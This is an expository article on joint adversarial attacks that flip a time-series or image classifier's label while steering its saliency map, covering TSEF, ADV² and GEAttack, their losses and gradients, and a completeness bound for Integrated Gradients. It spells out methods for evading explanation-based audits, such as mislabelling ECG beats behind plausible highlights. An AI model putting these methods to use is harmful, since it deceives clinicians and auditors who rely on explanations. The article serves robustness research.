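# Joint adversarial attacks on time-series classifiers and their saliency explanations

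## Time-series classifiers, saliency explanations and adversarial changes

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage across a patient's chest or the readings of a motion sensor on a wrist. A time-series classifier is a model, now usually a neural network, that assigns each sequence to a class. Because the network's output comes without an explanation, engineers often pair it with an explainer, a method that scores how much each time step and channel of the input matters to the classifier's decision. These scores form a saliency map, which users typically see as a coloured band over the curve.

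A clinician using a classifier to label heartbeats in an electrocardiogram (ECG) might check the segment highlighted by a saliency map before acting on an abnormal label. She accepts the result if the highlight falls on a medically sensible part of the beat, and looks again if it is spread across the trace. This check could fail if someone slightly altered the recording before it reached the classifier, so that a normal beat was labelled abnormal while the highlight stayed in a sensible place. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced such a case with an attack they named TSEF. The classifier labelled the original beat normal and the altered beat abnormal, and the saliency map of the altered beat concentrated on a band that the researchers had picked in advance. They constructed the case from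 an existing ECG dataset and describe no real incident of the kind.

In a joint attack, the attacker optimises a change to the input to control both the classifier's label and the explainer's saliency map. In a prediction-only attack, the attacker optimises only for the new label. The difference matters to anyone who relies on an explanation-based audit, trusting a prediction because its saliency map looks plausible or has not changed from an earlier reference. Wang and colleagues say that staff in intensive-care and ECG monitoring use explanations to validate alarms, but they do not measure how often staff formally compare maps.

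### The series, the map and the budget

The series $X$ is a table of $T$ time steps by $D$ channels. In the ECG data that Wang and colleagues used, one beat has 360 time steps and a single channel. In their activity-recognition data, PAM, one sample has 600 time steps from 17 sensor channels, or 10,200 numbers. The classifier $f$ takes $X$ and returns a score $f_c(X)$ for every class $c$; the predicted label $\hat{y}$ is the class with the highest score. The saliency map $A$ has the same shape as $X$, and a larger magnitude at $A_{t,d}$ means that channel $d$ at time $t$ mattered more. Some explainers also attach a sign, positive where a value raises the class score and negative where it lowers the score.

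The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of the same shape and submits $\tilde{X} = X + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the change at any single point:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_{t,d} |\delta_{t,d}| \le \varepsilon .$$

Signals come in different units and sizes, so Wang and colleagues scale the budget to the range of each series:

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon\,(\max X - \min X).$$

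They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. A beat that runs from −0.5 to 1.5 millivolts has a range of 2 millivolts, so the attacker may move each sample by up to 0.2 millivolts in either direction. The budget limits how far each point moves but not how many points move. A tall spike sets the range for the whole beat, and the flat stretches around it get the same allowance as the spike. A perturbation can therefore stay within the budget and still be visible to a trained eye.

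Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues assume white-box access, which means that the attacker knows the classifier and the explainer and can compute gradients through both. *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* (2024) defines weaker levels of access for attacks on classifiers alone. A black-box attacker sees only the predicted label or the confidence scores, and a grey-box attacker has some inside information. The paper calls white-box setups unrealistic because attackers typically have access only to the model's output probabilities.

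### Integrated Gradients

The simplest importance score is the gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes when one input value changes slightly. It fails where a model has saturated. Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023), in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, give the example $y = \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Once $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1, the output stays at zero and both gradients are zero, so both inputs look irrelevant even though together they reduced the output to zero.

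Integrated Gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gets round this by collecting gradients along a path. The user first picks a baseline series $B$, in time-series work usually all zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from $B$ to $X$, takes the gradient of the class score at each position on the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance that the input value has travelled:

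$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(X) = (X_{t,d} - B_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(B + \alpha (X - B)\big)}{\partial X_{t,d}}\, d\alpha .$$

In the saturated example, let both inputs equal 1 and the baseline equal 0. Each gradient is −1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so each input receives −0.5. The two scores sum to −1, which is exactly how far the output fell, from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the input. This holds in general. Summing over all points adds up the rate of change of $f_c$ along the path, and the total has to be the overall change:

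$$\sum_{t,d} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(X) = f_c(X) - f_c(B).$$

This property is called completeness, and according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. Several proofs single out Integrated Gradients as the only method that satisfies some list of such axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the path and the class of admissible methods in advance, so the proofs show less than they seem to. The baseline also remains a practical difficulty, because different baselines give different maps and Meng and colleagues found no established guidance for choosing one.

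The saliency map is computed for one class, the $c$ in the formula, which is usually the predicted class. When an attack changes the predicted label, the explainer differentiates a different output, and the map can change for that reason alone. Two-class problems can be an exception. If the two outputs are probabilities that sum to one, the gradients for one class are the negatives of those for the other, so a map that drops the signs is the same for both.

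### TimeX and TimeX++

TimeX, which Queen and colleagues published in 2023, learns to produce maps instead of computing them from the classifier's gradients. Its map is a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for every point, where 1 means keep and 0 means hide. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeX++*, describe the mechanism. TimeX makes a copy of the classifier, the surrogate. It hides part of the series with a mask $M$ and fills the hidden points with random values $b$, which it draws from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the data at that position:

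$$M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot b ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies point by point. Training then pushes the surrogate's output on this patched series towards the original classifier's output on the full one. A mask that hides something the classifier needs makes that agreement hard to reach. The surrogate is there because the original classifier never met patched series in its own training, and its output on them is unreliable.

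Liu and colleagues object to this design for two reasons. First, copying the classifier requires its architecture and parameters, which many users do not have. Second, the patched series can contain a clue to the label, such as large values for one class and small values for another, and the surrogate can learn to use this pattern, a problem they call signalling. The surrogate then agrees with the classifier even though the mask marks nothing that a person would accept as evidence.

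TimeX++ keeps the mask and drops the surrogate. Its starting point is the information bottleneck, the principle that a good explanation should retain as little as possible of the input and as much as possible about the label. With $S = M \odot X$ for the retained part and $Y$ for the label, that means minimising

$$I(X; S) - \alpha\, I(S; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long series, and the formula as it stands permits signalling. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced both terms.

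For compactness they use a penalty on the mask itself. A network called the extractor outputs a probability $\pi_{t,d}$ of keeping each point, and the penalty

$$\sum_{t,d} k(\pi_{t,d}), \quad \text{where } k(p) = p \ln(p/r) + (1-p) \ln\big((1-p)/(1-r)\big),$$

is zero when every probability equals a preset rate $r$ and grows as they depart from it. A further penalty on jumps between neighbouring time steps makes the mask form connected stretches instead of scattered dots. For the label, they go back to the original classifier. A second network, the conditioner, turns the patched series into one that resembles the training data, and the classifier has to give this new series the same label as it gave the original. Because the classifier is no longer a copy in training, it cannot learn to read a hint.

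Neither TimeX nor TimeX++ takes the class as an input when it produces a saliency map. The TimeX++ extractor receives only the series $X$ and returns one map regardless of the label the classifier assigns. In TimeX, according to Liu and colleagues, the surrogate has to reproduce the classifier's whole output, so the class again affects the map only through training. Flipping the label changes which class Integrated Gradients explains, but it does not by itself change a TimeX or TimeX++ map. An attack can still change these maps, but only by changing the series.

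Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, adapted Integrated Gradients so that only random segments of the series shrink to zero while the rest keep their real values, but the method loses completeness. *TimeSAE* (2026) uses sparse decoding and scored above TimeX and TimeX++ in its paper's tests. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends TimeX++ to counterfactuals, which are altered series that the classifier would label differently. Wang and colleagues attacked Integrated Gradients, TimeX and TimeX++, but not these three newer explainers.

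### Doubts that predate the attacks

Saliency methods had problems on time series even before anyone tried to attack them. In 2020 Ismail and colleagues built synthetic multichannel series with known informative time steps and channels, and tested saliency methods on recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, many of the methods were unreliable across all three architectures. Ismail and colleagues proposed a fix that first finds the important time steps and then scores the channels within them. Their benchmark predates TimeX, so its results apply to Integrated Gradients and related methods, not to the mask-based explainers.

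Later work found a cause in the way many explainers probe a classifier, which is to replace values with zeros. Meng and colleagues argue that this produces series unlike anything in the training data, on which the classifier's behaviour may not reflect what it has learned. The damage is much harder to see in a time series than in an image with a blanked-out patch, so the resulting saliency map can be meaningless without looking so. Jang and colleagues similarly object that the path Integrated Gradients takes from an all-zero baseline runs through scaled-down copies of the series, which may also be unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

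Jang and colleagues also found a fault in how researchers grade explainers. A common test deletes all of a map's highest-ranked points at once and measures how much the prediction changes, so effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose one map picks two points that contribute +0.3 and −0.3 to the class score, and another picks two points that contribute +0.05 each. Deleting the first pair doesn't change the prediction, while deleting the second pair changes it by 0.1, so the test ranks the second map higher even though its points have smaller effects. Their replacement, cumulative prediction difference, deletes points one at a time and adds up the absolute size of each change.

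The replacement measure reverses the ranking. On MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records used to predict mortality, Integrated Gradients scored 0.342 with 50 points deleted, compared with 0.064 for TimeX and 0.027 for TimeX++. Liu and colleagues had reported TimeX++ as the best explainer on eight datasets. Some caution is warranted because the new measure comes from the same group as TIMING, which scores highest on it at 0.366, about one standard error above plain Integrated Gradients.

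Synthetic data does not settle the matter either. On a dataset called Switch-Feature, two mask-based methods, Extrmask and ContraLSP, recovered the planted signal better than TIMING but scored lower on cumulative prediction difference. Jang and colleagues note that a network is not guaranteed to rely on the planted region. The same caveat applies to joint attacks, because Wang and colleagues use planted regions as the reference explanation (the pattern the attacker wants the explainer to show) in their synthetic experiments. A saliency map that highlights the planted region therefore may not show what the classifier used.

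### Attacks on the label alone

The standard prediction-only attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues described in 2017. The attacker chooses a target label $y'$, the wrong class that the classifier should output, and a loss $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ that is small when the classifier outputs it. Each round has two parts. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at every point of the series and shifts every point by a small fixed step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Any point that has strayed further than the budget from its original value then goes back to the limit. In symbols,

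$$X^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon'}\Big( X^{(k)} - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X L_{\mathrm{cls}}(f(X^{(k)}), y')\big) \Big),$$

where $\Pi_{\varepsilon'}$ is the return to the budget, the "projection" of the name.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves points with little influence as far as points with a lot, and the attack changes nearly the whole series. This makes it strong, because changes that are trivial individually add up to a new label. To a first approximation, one step lowers the loss by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute gradients over all points, and in a PAM sample that sum has 10,200 terms.

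Two attacks designed for time series are more selective about what they change. BlackTreeS, from *Black-box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (2023), assumes that the attacker has no access to gradients and faces a detector that screens for tampered inputs. To avoid detection, it limits the number of points it alters. A tree search looks for the positions that influence the output most, and the attacker estimates gradients only for those positions. According to Wang and colleagues, SFAttack, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2025, confines changes to shapelets, short subsequences whose shape distinguishes one class from another. Within shapelets, it changes only the high-frequency components, the small, rapid fluctuations that people are less likely to notice.

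Wang and colleagues adapted these attacks for comparison with TSEF so that each one pushes the classifier towards a chosen target label under the same budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. None of the three attacks has a term for the saliency map, so any change they cause in the map is a by-product.

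## How one loss targets both the label and the explanation

An attacker can change both the predicted label and the saliency map with one optimisation by adding a term for the map to the loss of a prediction-only attack. The new term depends on what the attacker wants the map to show, which varies between published attacks.

Some attacks keep the predicted label but change the saliency map, which misleads the user about why the classifier made its decision. Wang and colleagues report that Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of neural networks is fragile*, found that imperceptible changes to an image could drastically alter the maps of popular gradient-based explainers without changing the label. Dombrowski and colleagues pursued the same goal that year in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. In 2022 Ivankay and colleagues extended this work to text by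 rewording passages in ways that preserve their meaning but change which words the explainer marks.

Other attacks change the label but keep the original map, which hides the change from an audit that relies on explanations. An attacker can also change both to chosen targets, for example by forcing the label "abnormal" while making the map highlight a stretch of the heartbeat that it did not highlight before.

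Only attacks that change the label count as joint attacks here. The mathematics is the same whether the attacker keeps the original saliency map or imposes a new one, because only the reference explanation that the attacker supplies differs.

### The constrained problem

Let $H$ be the explainer, so that $A = H(X)$ is the saliency map of the series $X$, and let $A'$ be the reference explanation. Wang and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

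$$\min_{\tilde{X}}\ d\big(H(\tilde{X}), A'\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(\tilde{X}) = y', \quad \|\tilde{X} - X\|_\infty \le \varepsilon' ,$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two maps are. The target label and the budget are conditions that the attacked series either meets or fails, while the map only has to come as close to the reference as those conditions allow. This matches what an attacker needs. A label that almost flips is useless, but a map that almost matches may still pass an audit.

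A series of four time steps is small enough to solve by hand. Take $x = (1.0,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2)$ and a classifier with the score

$$z = x_1 - x_2 - x_3 - x_4 - 0.2 ,$$

which assigns label A if $z$ is above 0 and label B otherwise. The explainer gives each step its share of the total of |weight × input|. For a linear score like this one, weight times input is exactly what Integrated Gradients returns with an all-zero baseline. The attacker wants label B, has a budget of 0.1 per step, and chooses a reference explanation that puts all the weight on step 1.

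| Input | $x_1$ | Sum of the other three | $z$ | Label | Share of step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A | 0.625 |
| Full prediction-only step | 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.20 | B | 0.50 |
| Explanation only | 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | A | 0.79 |
| Joint solution | 0.9 | 0.71 | −0.01 | B | 0.56 |

The prediction-only attacker lowers step 1 by the full 0.1 and raises each of the other three steps by the same amount. The score falls by 0.4, twice the drop needed to flip the label, and step 1's share of the saliency map falls to a half. An attacker who targets only the map moves every step in the opposite direction, because the two aims conflict at all four steps. This raises step 1's share to 0.79 but pushes the score deeper into label A.

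The joint solution flips the label with almost nothing to spare. It still lowers step 1 by the full 0.1, which looks wasteful because this reduces the very input that the map should highlight. However, lowering $x_1$ means that the other three steps need to rise by less. On the boundary $z = 0$, the other three sum to $x_1 - 0.2$, so the share of step 1 is

$$\frac{x_1}{x_1 + (x_1 - 0.2)} = \frac{1}{2 - 0.2/x_1} ,$$

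which grows as $x_1$ shrinks. The best value is therefore the smallest one that the budget allows, 0.9, with a share of 0.5625 on the boundary itself. No series within the budget combines label B with the clean share of 0.625.

### The weighted loss

Real classifiers do not permit a solution by hand, and gradient descent cannot work with the label condition directly. The predicted label stays the same under nearly all tiny changes and then jumps, so it has no useful slope. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, replaced such conditions with penalties when they built ADV², a joint attack on image classifiers. In the notation used here, the weighted problem is

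$$\min_{\tilde{X}}\ \underbrace{d\big(H(\tilde{X}), A'\big)}_{\text{explanation-alignment loss}} + \ \lambda\, \underbrace{L_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(\tilde{X}), y'\big)}_{\text{classification loss}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{X} - X\|_\infty \le \varepsilon' .$$

The budget remains a hard limit. PGD can run as before, using the gradient of the whole sum instead of the gradient of $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$.

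The classification loss is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_{y'}$, where $p_{y'}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label. It equals 4.6 at a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%. Attackers use it because it has a nonzero gradient well before the label flips. It also keeps falling after the flip, so the weighted loss favors higher confidence in the target label than the constrained problem requires.

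Wang and colleagues list three options for the distance $d$: mean squared error, cosine distance, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence after normalisation. Mean squared error averages the squared gap between the two maps over all $T \times D$ points, so it depends on the scale of the scores. In the four-step example, the raw scores are (1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the reference is (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives an error of 0.03. If the explainer returned scores a tenth as large, the error would rise to 0.20, although the map would look identical as a coloured band.

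Cosine distance removes this dependence by comparing only the directions of the two maps:

$$d_{\cos}(A, A') = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t,d} A_{t,d}\, A'_{t,d}}{\|A\|_2\, \|A'\|_2} .$$

It gives 0.055 for the clean map of the example at either scale. KL divergence first rescales each map so that its entries are non-negative and sum to one, and then compares the maps as if they were probability distributions. With the reference placed first,

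$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(A, A') = \sum_{t,d} A'_{t,d} \log \frac{A'_{t,d}}{A_{t,d}} .$$

The sum covers only points where the reference is above zero. Saliency elsewhere still raises the divergence, because it takes weight away from those points. When the reference puts all its weight on step 1, the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of that step's share, which is 0.47 for the clean input. The order of the two maps matters because, with the reference in the denominator, any saliency where the reference is zero would make the divergence infinite.

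PGD moves each point according to the sign of the combined gradient, so the weight $\lambda$ matters only at points where the gradients of the two terms have opposite signs. At those points, the term with the larger weighted gradient determines the direction. A large $\lambda$ therefore brings the attack close to a prediction-only attack, and a small one risks leaving the label unchanged.

Papers differ in where they put this weight. Zhang and colleagues attach $\lambda$ to the explanation term, so a large value favours the map, and Wang and colleagues use both conventions in the same paper. A weight of $\lambda$ on one term is equivalent to a weight of $1/\lambda$ on the other, because multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant does not change where its minimum is.

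The weighted loss does not always have the same solution as the constrained problem. In the four-step example, with KL divergence as the distance and $\ln(1 + e^z)$ as the cross-entropy for label B, the lowest combined loss lies at an input that keeps label A when $\lambda$ is below about 1.29. Above that value, it lies at the full prediction-only step, with its share of 0.50. No value of $\lambda$ gives the joint solution in between, because the cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence in label B grows beyond the boundary, while the explanation term rises more and more slowly as the other steps grow. With a classification loss that drops to zero once the label flips, the minimum would lie at the boundary if that loss had a large enough weight.

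One version of ADV², by Zhang and colleagues, comes close to the constrained problem because it again treats the label as a condition to meet while changing the map. It first changes the image to lower the classification loss, then searches for the largest step on the explanation term that keeps the target class above a set confidence.

### Gradients through the explainer

To lower the explanation-alignment loss, the attacker needs to know how the map responds to each input value. For squared error the chain rule gives

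$$\frac{\partial}{\partial X_j} \sum_i (A_i - A'_i)^2 = 2 \sum_i (A_i - A'_i)\, \frac{\partial A_i}{\partial X_j} ,$$

where $i$ and $j$ each run over all points of the series. The last factor is a derivative of the explainer. If the map is itself a gradient, $A_i = \partial f_c / \partial X_i$, then this factor is a second derivative of the classifier, $\partial^2 f_c / \partial X_i \partial X_j$. The table of all such second derivatives is the Hessian. For one PAM sample it would hold about 104 million numbers, but software for automatic differentiation can compute the weighted sum above without ever building the table.

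Networks with ReLU units pose a harder problem. A ReLU returns $\max(0, u)$ for its input $u$, so its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A network made of linear layers and ReLUs divides the input space into regions within which every class score is linear in the input. The gradient is constant inside each region and jumps where two regions meet. An attacker who differentiates the map to find out how to change it therefore gets zero almost everywhere.

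The four-step classifier is an extreme case with a single region. Its gradient has magnitude 1 at every step for every input, so a plain gradient map would always be (1, 1, 1, 1) and no attack could change it.

Zhang and colleagues say that the Hessian of the model's prediction is all zeros for ReLU networks. Strictly, this is true only of the raw class scores. If the explainer differentiates the probability instead, the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities adds curvature. This curvature fades as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so it helps the attacker little once the classifier is very confident.

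Their remedy is to replace the slope of the ReLU with a function that changes gradually:

$$h(u) = \begin{cases} 1 + u/\sqrt{u^2 + \tau} & u < 0 \\ u/\sqrt{u^2 + \tau} & u \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant. Away from zero, $h$ is close to 0 on the negative side and close to 1 on the positive side, like the slope it replaces. Its own slope is $\tau/(u^2+\tau)^{3/2}$ on both sides, which is small for large inputs but never zero. The pieces do not join at $u = 0$, where $h$ drops from 1 to 0.

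The attacker makes this substitution only when computing gradients, so the original classifier still assigns the label. Zhang and colleagues also tried the sigmoid function, which is the slope of softplus, a common smooth version of the ReLU. They report that $h$ worked significantly better than either the sigmoid or the unmodified slope.

Integrated Gradients is partly protected from this problem because it multiplies the gradients by the distance from the baseline. Differentiating its formula from the previous section gives two terms:

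$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial X_j} = \mathbf{1}[i = j] \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial X_i}\, d\alpha \; + \; (X_i - B_i) \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 f_c}{\partial X_i\, \partial X_j}\, d\alpha ,$$

with all derivatives taken at the point $B + \alpha(X - B)$ on the path. The first term needs no second derivatives, so an attacker can always change a point's score by changing that point. The second term, which carries the influence of one point on another's score, vanishes in a ReLU network if software computes it in the ordinary way.

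For the saturated function $\max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, automatic differentiation gives the attacker the wrong gradient of the explanation. With a zero baseline and positive inputs that sum to more than 1, the Integrated Gradients score of $x_1$ is $-x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the derivative of this score is +0.25 with respect to $x_2$ and −0.25 with respect to $x_1$. Automatic differentiation at fixed positions on the path returns 0 and −0.5 instead. A larger $x_2$ makes the output reach zero earlier on the path, but automatic differentiation misses this effect because it occurs entirely at the kink. Smoothing spreads the kink over a short interval, where the second derivative can capture the effect.

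Mask-based explainers avoid this difficulty. For TimeX++, $\partial A_i / \partial X_j$ is an ordinary first derivative of the extractor. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues attack transformers, which also have some curvature, even with ReLUs, because their attention layers multiply transformed inputs together and apply a softmax.

### ADV² on images

ADV² was the first general joint attack, and Zhang and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of the security of classifiers paired with explainers. They first look for the smallest change to an image that produces exactly a chosen label and a chosen map. These conditions are too irregular to handle for deep networks, so they move to the weighted form, with $-\log p_{y'}$ as the classification loss and the squared distance between maps as the explanation-alignment loss. They then run PGD, letting each pixel value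 change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

This procedure often failed when applied directly, for reasons that depended on the explainer. Zhang and colleagues chose four explainers that compute maps in different ways and adapted the attack to each.

GRAD uses the absolute gradient of the class probability as its saliency map. Attacking it required a softened target in the classification loss, in addition to the smoothed slope described above. Without the softened target, the attack sometimes reached images that the classifier assigned to the target class with probability 1. The gradient of the classification loss was then zero, and the search stalled before finding a suitable map.

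CAM, or class activation mapping, reads its map from inside the network. The last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse images $a_k$, each of which responds to some visual feature, and CAM adds them up with the weights $w_{k,c}$ that connect each feature to class $c$:

$$A_{i,j} = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k[i,j] .$$

This is a forward computation through most of the classifier, so first derivatives are enough and the basic attack works without special treatment.

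RTS trains a separate network to predict the map in a single pass. Its encoder extracts features from the image, and its masking model turns those features into a map. Comparing only the final maps gave the attack too little guidance, so Zhang and colleagues added a term that pulls the encoder's output for the attacked image towards its output for the target class.

MASK runs a separate optimisation for each image, searching for a small region whose replacement by noise sharply lowers the probability of the predicted class. The attacker therefore has no formula or trained network to differentiate, and every change to the image calls for a new search, so one optimisation problem sits inside another. Zhang and colleagues alternate between updating an estimate of the mask for the current image and changing the image so that the mask predicted for the next update moves towards the reference.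 The estimate would otherwise drift, so from time to time they run the real explainer and replace the estimate with its result.

The main test used two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each classifier, the test used 1,000 validation images that the classifier labelled correctly, randomly assigned target classes, and the map of the unaltered image as the reference explanation. The table shows the attack success rate for both classifiers and, for ResNet-50 only, the average difference per pixel between the original and attacked maps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

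| Explainer | ADV² success, ResNet-50 | ADV² success, DenseNet-169 | Map difference after PGD | Map difference after ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Controlling the map barely reduced the attack's success at changing the label. The classifiers gave the wrong labels an average probability of at least 0.98 for every explainer. The map improved least for GRAD, where PGD alone had already disturbed it least. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GRAD resists the attack better because the attack has to use the classifier's gradient to change the label while leaving the same gradient intact to preserve the map.

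A small average difference can hide a change in the highlighted region, so the researchers also measured overlap. They applied a threshold to each map, then divided the area highlighted in both maps by the area highlighted in at least one. On ResNet-50, the score for MASK was 0.21 under PGD and 0.65 under ADV², and the score for RTS was 0.29 under PGD and 0.93 under ADV². All four explainers scored above 0.5 under ADV². The researchers treated maps above that cutoff as plausible, borrowing it from object detection, where it decides whether a predicted box counts as a hit. They also describe the attacked maps as perceptually indistinguishable from the originals, but they base this on their own inspection of examples and report no test of whether human reviewers would notice the difference.

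The attack also worked outside ImageNet. On a competition-winning model that sorts skin-lesion images into seven diseases, the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four explainers. Another version of ADV² shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. It kept the maps much closer to the originals than a prediction-only attack of the same kind did, although it was less effective against MASK than against the other explainers.

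Zhang and colleagues then tested whether they could impose a map unrelated to the image. They drew a rectangle or circle at a random place and used it as the target map, together with a random target label. On ResNet-50, the attack produced the target label at least 99% of the time. The CAM map ended at an average difference of 0.04 from the random patch and 0.50 from the original map, so the attacker controlled it almost completely. The attacker had much less control over the GRAD map, which ended at 0.10 from the patch and 0.16 from the original. In a further test, the attack gave an image one wrong label and the map of an image from a different class, with 100% label success.

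From these tests they infer a "prediction-interpretation gap", meaning that an explainer describes only part of what drives the classifier. Each of the four explainers relies on one aspect: GRAD on the gradient, CAM on the deep features, MASK on how the output changes when parts of the input are missing, and RTS on the features of its own encoder. An attacked image only has to resemble the original in the aspect that the explainer uses.

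A transfer test supports this account. Images crafted against GRAD had GRAD maps within 0.04 of the originals, but their CAM and RTS maps each differed by 0.24, slightly more than after plain PGD. The explainers evidently respond to different properties of the classifier.

This does not prove that the attack needs a gap to succeed. An attacker can adjust 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and Zhang and colleagues take the random-patch result as a sign that the space of adversarial images is large enough to contain ones with a chosen map. With so many values to adjust, an attacker might achieve both aims even against an explainer that leaves nothing out. In the four-step example, the map accounts for the score exactly, yet the attacker can still choose among inputs with label B whose share for step 1 ranges from 0.50 to 0.56. Low transfer shows that explainers differ, but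 it does not show how much of the attack's success comes from an incomplete explainer and how much from a large input.

In the ADV² paper, Zhang and colleagues assume white-box access to both the classifier and the explainer. They argue that an attacker could approximate both by querying the system and training substitutes, but they leave such black-box attacks to later work. Wang and colleagues, who later adapted ADV² to time series as a comparison for their own attack, incorrectly describe the original in an appendix as a demonstration of black-box attacks.

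### The graph version

Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, applied the idea to networks that label the nodes of a graph. Their attack, GEAttack, adds false edges to a target node to force a chosen label, and penalises the weight that the explainer gives to those edges. This is meant to keep the added edges out of the explanation, rather than to reproduce a reference map. The main explainer, GNNExplainer, runs its own optimisation, so the attacker, again with white-box access, differentiates through its update steps. GEAttack reached 100% targeted success on three datasets, although they tested it only on nodes that a simpler attack had already fooled. On the ACM dataset, a score for how highly the explainer ranked the false edges was 24, compared with 47 for Nettack, a strong attack that targets only the prediction. On the other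 two datasets, GEAttack improved on Nettack by only one or two points, which is within the reported variation between runs. Fan and colleagues say that the two goals "essentially contradict each other", because the edges that cause the new label are the ones that an explainer of that label should find.

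## Why changing the label tends to disturb the explanation

The conflict that Fan and colleagues describe depends on the explainer being good. Integrated Gradients creates a milder conflict even if its maps are poor explanations. By completeness, the scores in a map add up to the class score minus a constant, so any change in the class score must change at least one score in the map.

### A bound from completeness

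Take the map for a fixed class $c$ and use the same baseline for both inputs. Subtracting the completeness equation for $X$ from the one for $\tilde{X}$ removes the baseline score:

$$\sum_{t,d} \big(\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(\tilde{X}) - \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(X)\big) = f_c(\tilde{X}) - f_c(X) .$$

A sum of signed changes can never be larger than the sum of their absolute sizes, so

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(\tilde{X}) - \mathrm{IG}(X)\|_1 \ge |f_c(\tilde{X}) - f_c(X)| ,$$

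where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values over all points. If an attack lowers the score of the original class by 3, the map for that class must move by at least 3 in total. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, completeness holds for every path method, meaning any method that collects gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. The bound therefore applies to all of them. It does not apply to TimeX or TimeX++, because their masks do not add up to a class score.

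In the four-step example, the full prediction-only step lowers $z$ by 0.4. The Integrated Gradients scores go from (1.0, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2) to (0.9, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3), a total movement of 0.4. This is the minimum for that drop in $z$, because all four scores change in the same direction.

In deeper networks, attribution changes of opposite sign can cancel in the sum, so the map can change much more than the score. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) encountered this in *Robust Attribution Regularization* when training image classifiers to have stable attributions. If the training penalty sums signed changes in attribution, the method reduces to ordinary training for robust predictions, and the penalty misses large changes that cancel. Penalizing absolute changes prevents this, although the two penalties coincide for one-layer classifiers like the four-step one. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional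 Robustness* (2020) also used completeness to present attributional robustness as an extension of robust prediction. When Chen and colleagues attacked one flower photograph without changing the predicted label, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the attack overlapped by only 0.1%.

The bound is thus a minimum, and it is low for long series. A total movement of 3 averages 0.008 per point over the 360 points of a heartbeat and 0.0003 over the 10,200 points of a PAM sample. If the explainer differentiates probabilities instead of raw class scores, the score can change by at most 1, so the bound cannot exceed 1.

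The attacker can also satisfy the bound without the auditor seeing any change. Suppose the scores in a map are (4, 1, 1) and the attack halves them to (2, 0.5, 0.5). The class score falls by 3 and the map moves by 3, as the bound requires. But the two maps would look identical in software that rescales each map to a maximum of 1 before drawing it. Cosine distance and KL divergence after normalisation would both be zero.

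The map can also move without changing measures that use only the order of the scores. If every score in a heartbeat's map fell by 3/360, the map would have moved by 3, but the order of the scores would be the same. Wang and colleagues report an alignment score (AUPRC), the area under the precision-recall curve when the saliency map serves to recover the reference explanation. A perfect match scores 1, and the score depends only on this order. They also report AUP and AUR, which depend on the values because they average precision and recall over fixed thresholds between 0 and 1. Such a uniform change may not be possible on a real network within the budget, but the bound does not rule it out.

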